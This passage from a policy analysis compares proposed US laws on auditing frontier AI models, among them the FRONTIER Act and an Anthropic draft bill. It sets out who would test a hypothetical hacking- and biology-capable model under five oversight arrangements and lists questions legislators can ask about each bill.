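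The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, includes some of these protections. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors, and GAO would report each year on their independence from the industry. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier draft would have had CAISI certify the auditors. Moving this job to a regulator makes sense because NIST's measurement staff would otherwise have to discipline firms whose technical help they might need.

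OpenAI supports a bill that would require large developers to publish a redacted compliance audit every year, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor to assess continuously whether their safeguards were adequate. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

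The developer would still choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The bill also gives private firms a larger role than that recommended by Stein and colleagues, who would leave compliance audits to the market but want public bodies directly involved in testing for the most dangerous capabilities.

Another weakness is the bill's definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10²⁶ training operations. The under secretary could raise this threshold but apparently not lower it, so a model trained with fewer operations would not be covered, even if it were just as dangerous.

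Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with looser rules for auditors. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). They too would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But they could certify themselves, and the department could not set standards for them, Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

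Under the draft, the department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the auditors. The draft requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it available. The government gave little explanation when it shut foreign nationals out of Anthropic's models in June, which is a reasonable argument for involving a court. It does not justify weak auditors, because a judge needs good evidence at least as much as an official does.

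Both bills would override state laws such as Illinois's. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws. If Congress passed either bill before 2028, Illinois's audits might never begin, and there would be no state experience to learn from.

### One model under five arrangements

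Suppose a developer is about to release a closed model that is excellent at hacking and might be able to help someone make a biological weapon. The Army is negotiating a contract to use the model in a division headquarters. The table shows what would happen under each arrangement if it were the only one in force. The military's own testers are included only where they are part of the arrangement.

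| Arrangement | Who tests what | Who sees the result | What nobody tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian office, as in H.R. 9363 | The center tests hacking and biology if the developer agrees, with secret knowledge only if other agencies lend it | The government and the developer; the public if the director chooses and the developer consents where necessary | Whether the headquarters works better with the model |
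| Defense and intelligence agencies, as under Executive Order 14409 | The NSA tests hacking; military testers may test the headquarters | Officials, and the developer "as appropriate" | Biology |
| Split by classification, as in late 2026 | The NIST center tests hacking and published biology; the NSA runs secret hacking tests; military testers may test the headquarters | The public may see the NIST center's results; cleared officials see the rest | Biology that requires secret knowledge |
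| Research centers, as Liu proposes | The centers check the NSA's hacking test | The NSA and other agencies in the process | Biology and the headquarters |
| Licensed auditors, as in the FRONTIER Act | A private firm assesses the developer's safeguards against hacking and biological risks | The public sees a redacted compliance audit; Commerce hears of an imminent risk | The headquarters, and biology that requires secret knowledge |

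The uncertain biological skill is the hardest part because a laboratory study with volunteers could take months, while the Defense Department wants new models in use within 30 days of release. A sensible rule would be to assume the skill is dangerous and keep the strongest biological safeguards on until someone has tested it. The Army would lose little, because headquarters work rarely involves growing microbes.

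The contract causes another problem because the department has sought permission to use models for any lawful purpose, so the developer might supply a version that refuses less. The civilian evaluators would have tested the public version's safeguards and the military testers would be checking supply plans, so nobody would have examined what a disloyal user could do with the military version.

The military's own rules may not catch this in time. The assessment framework that Congress ordered is not due until June 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the required assessments exclude systems that have few users or are used only for research or testing. The assessments would probably cover the headquarters model once it spread through the Army, but perhaps not a trial in a single division.

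A better allocation would combine several of the arrangements:

- The civilian center leads and keeps one file on the model, including the secret results.
- The NSA runs the secret hacking tests, and a research center checks its methods.
- Biologists with clearances, on loan from other agencies, join the civilian team.
- Military testers evaluate the headquarters with the exact version the Army will receive.
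- A private auditor, assigned by the government, checks whether the developer can keep the model from being stolen.

The center would publish a verdict on hacking and biology after the release, and the operational test office would report to Congress on the headquarters. This arrangement would still miss harm to ordinary consumers, such as bad medical advice, unless Congress also assigned someone to evaluate it.

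### What a legislator can check

None of these bills was close to becoming law in the autumn of 2026. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Legislators still have time to ask some simple questions about each bill. The last column gives the existing law on the operational test office for comparison.

| Question | H.R. 9363 (Commerce) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (Energy) | FRONTIER Act (private auditors), from its summary | Operational test office |
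|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the person in charge? | The commerce secretary appoints the director; no limit on removal | The energy secretary runs the program; no separate director | The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary; no limit on removal mentioned | The president, who must tell Congress why |
| Who can stop a public report? | The director, or a developer that withholds consent for its information | No public report required | Nobody can stop the yearly audit report, but it may have redactions | Nobody can stop the unclassified report to Congress; the department controls the website |
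| Can a developer refuse testing? | Yes | Not if it wants to release a covered model | Not if it is large enough | Yes, unless a contract says otherwise |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The government | The government | The developer, from a licensed list | The government |
| What must happen after a bad result? | Nothing | Nothing | The auditor refers an imminent risk to Commerce, which may suspend the model | Congress gets the verdict before full production of a major weapon |
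| When does the authority expire? | After five years | After seven years | No date mentioned | Never |

Legislators should also ask who can cut the staff. None of the four texts sets a minimum number of staff, which is why Hegseth could cut most of the operational test office's civilian positions without a change in the law. A bill could set a minimum, or require the secretary to explain any large cut to Congress 60 days before making it.
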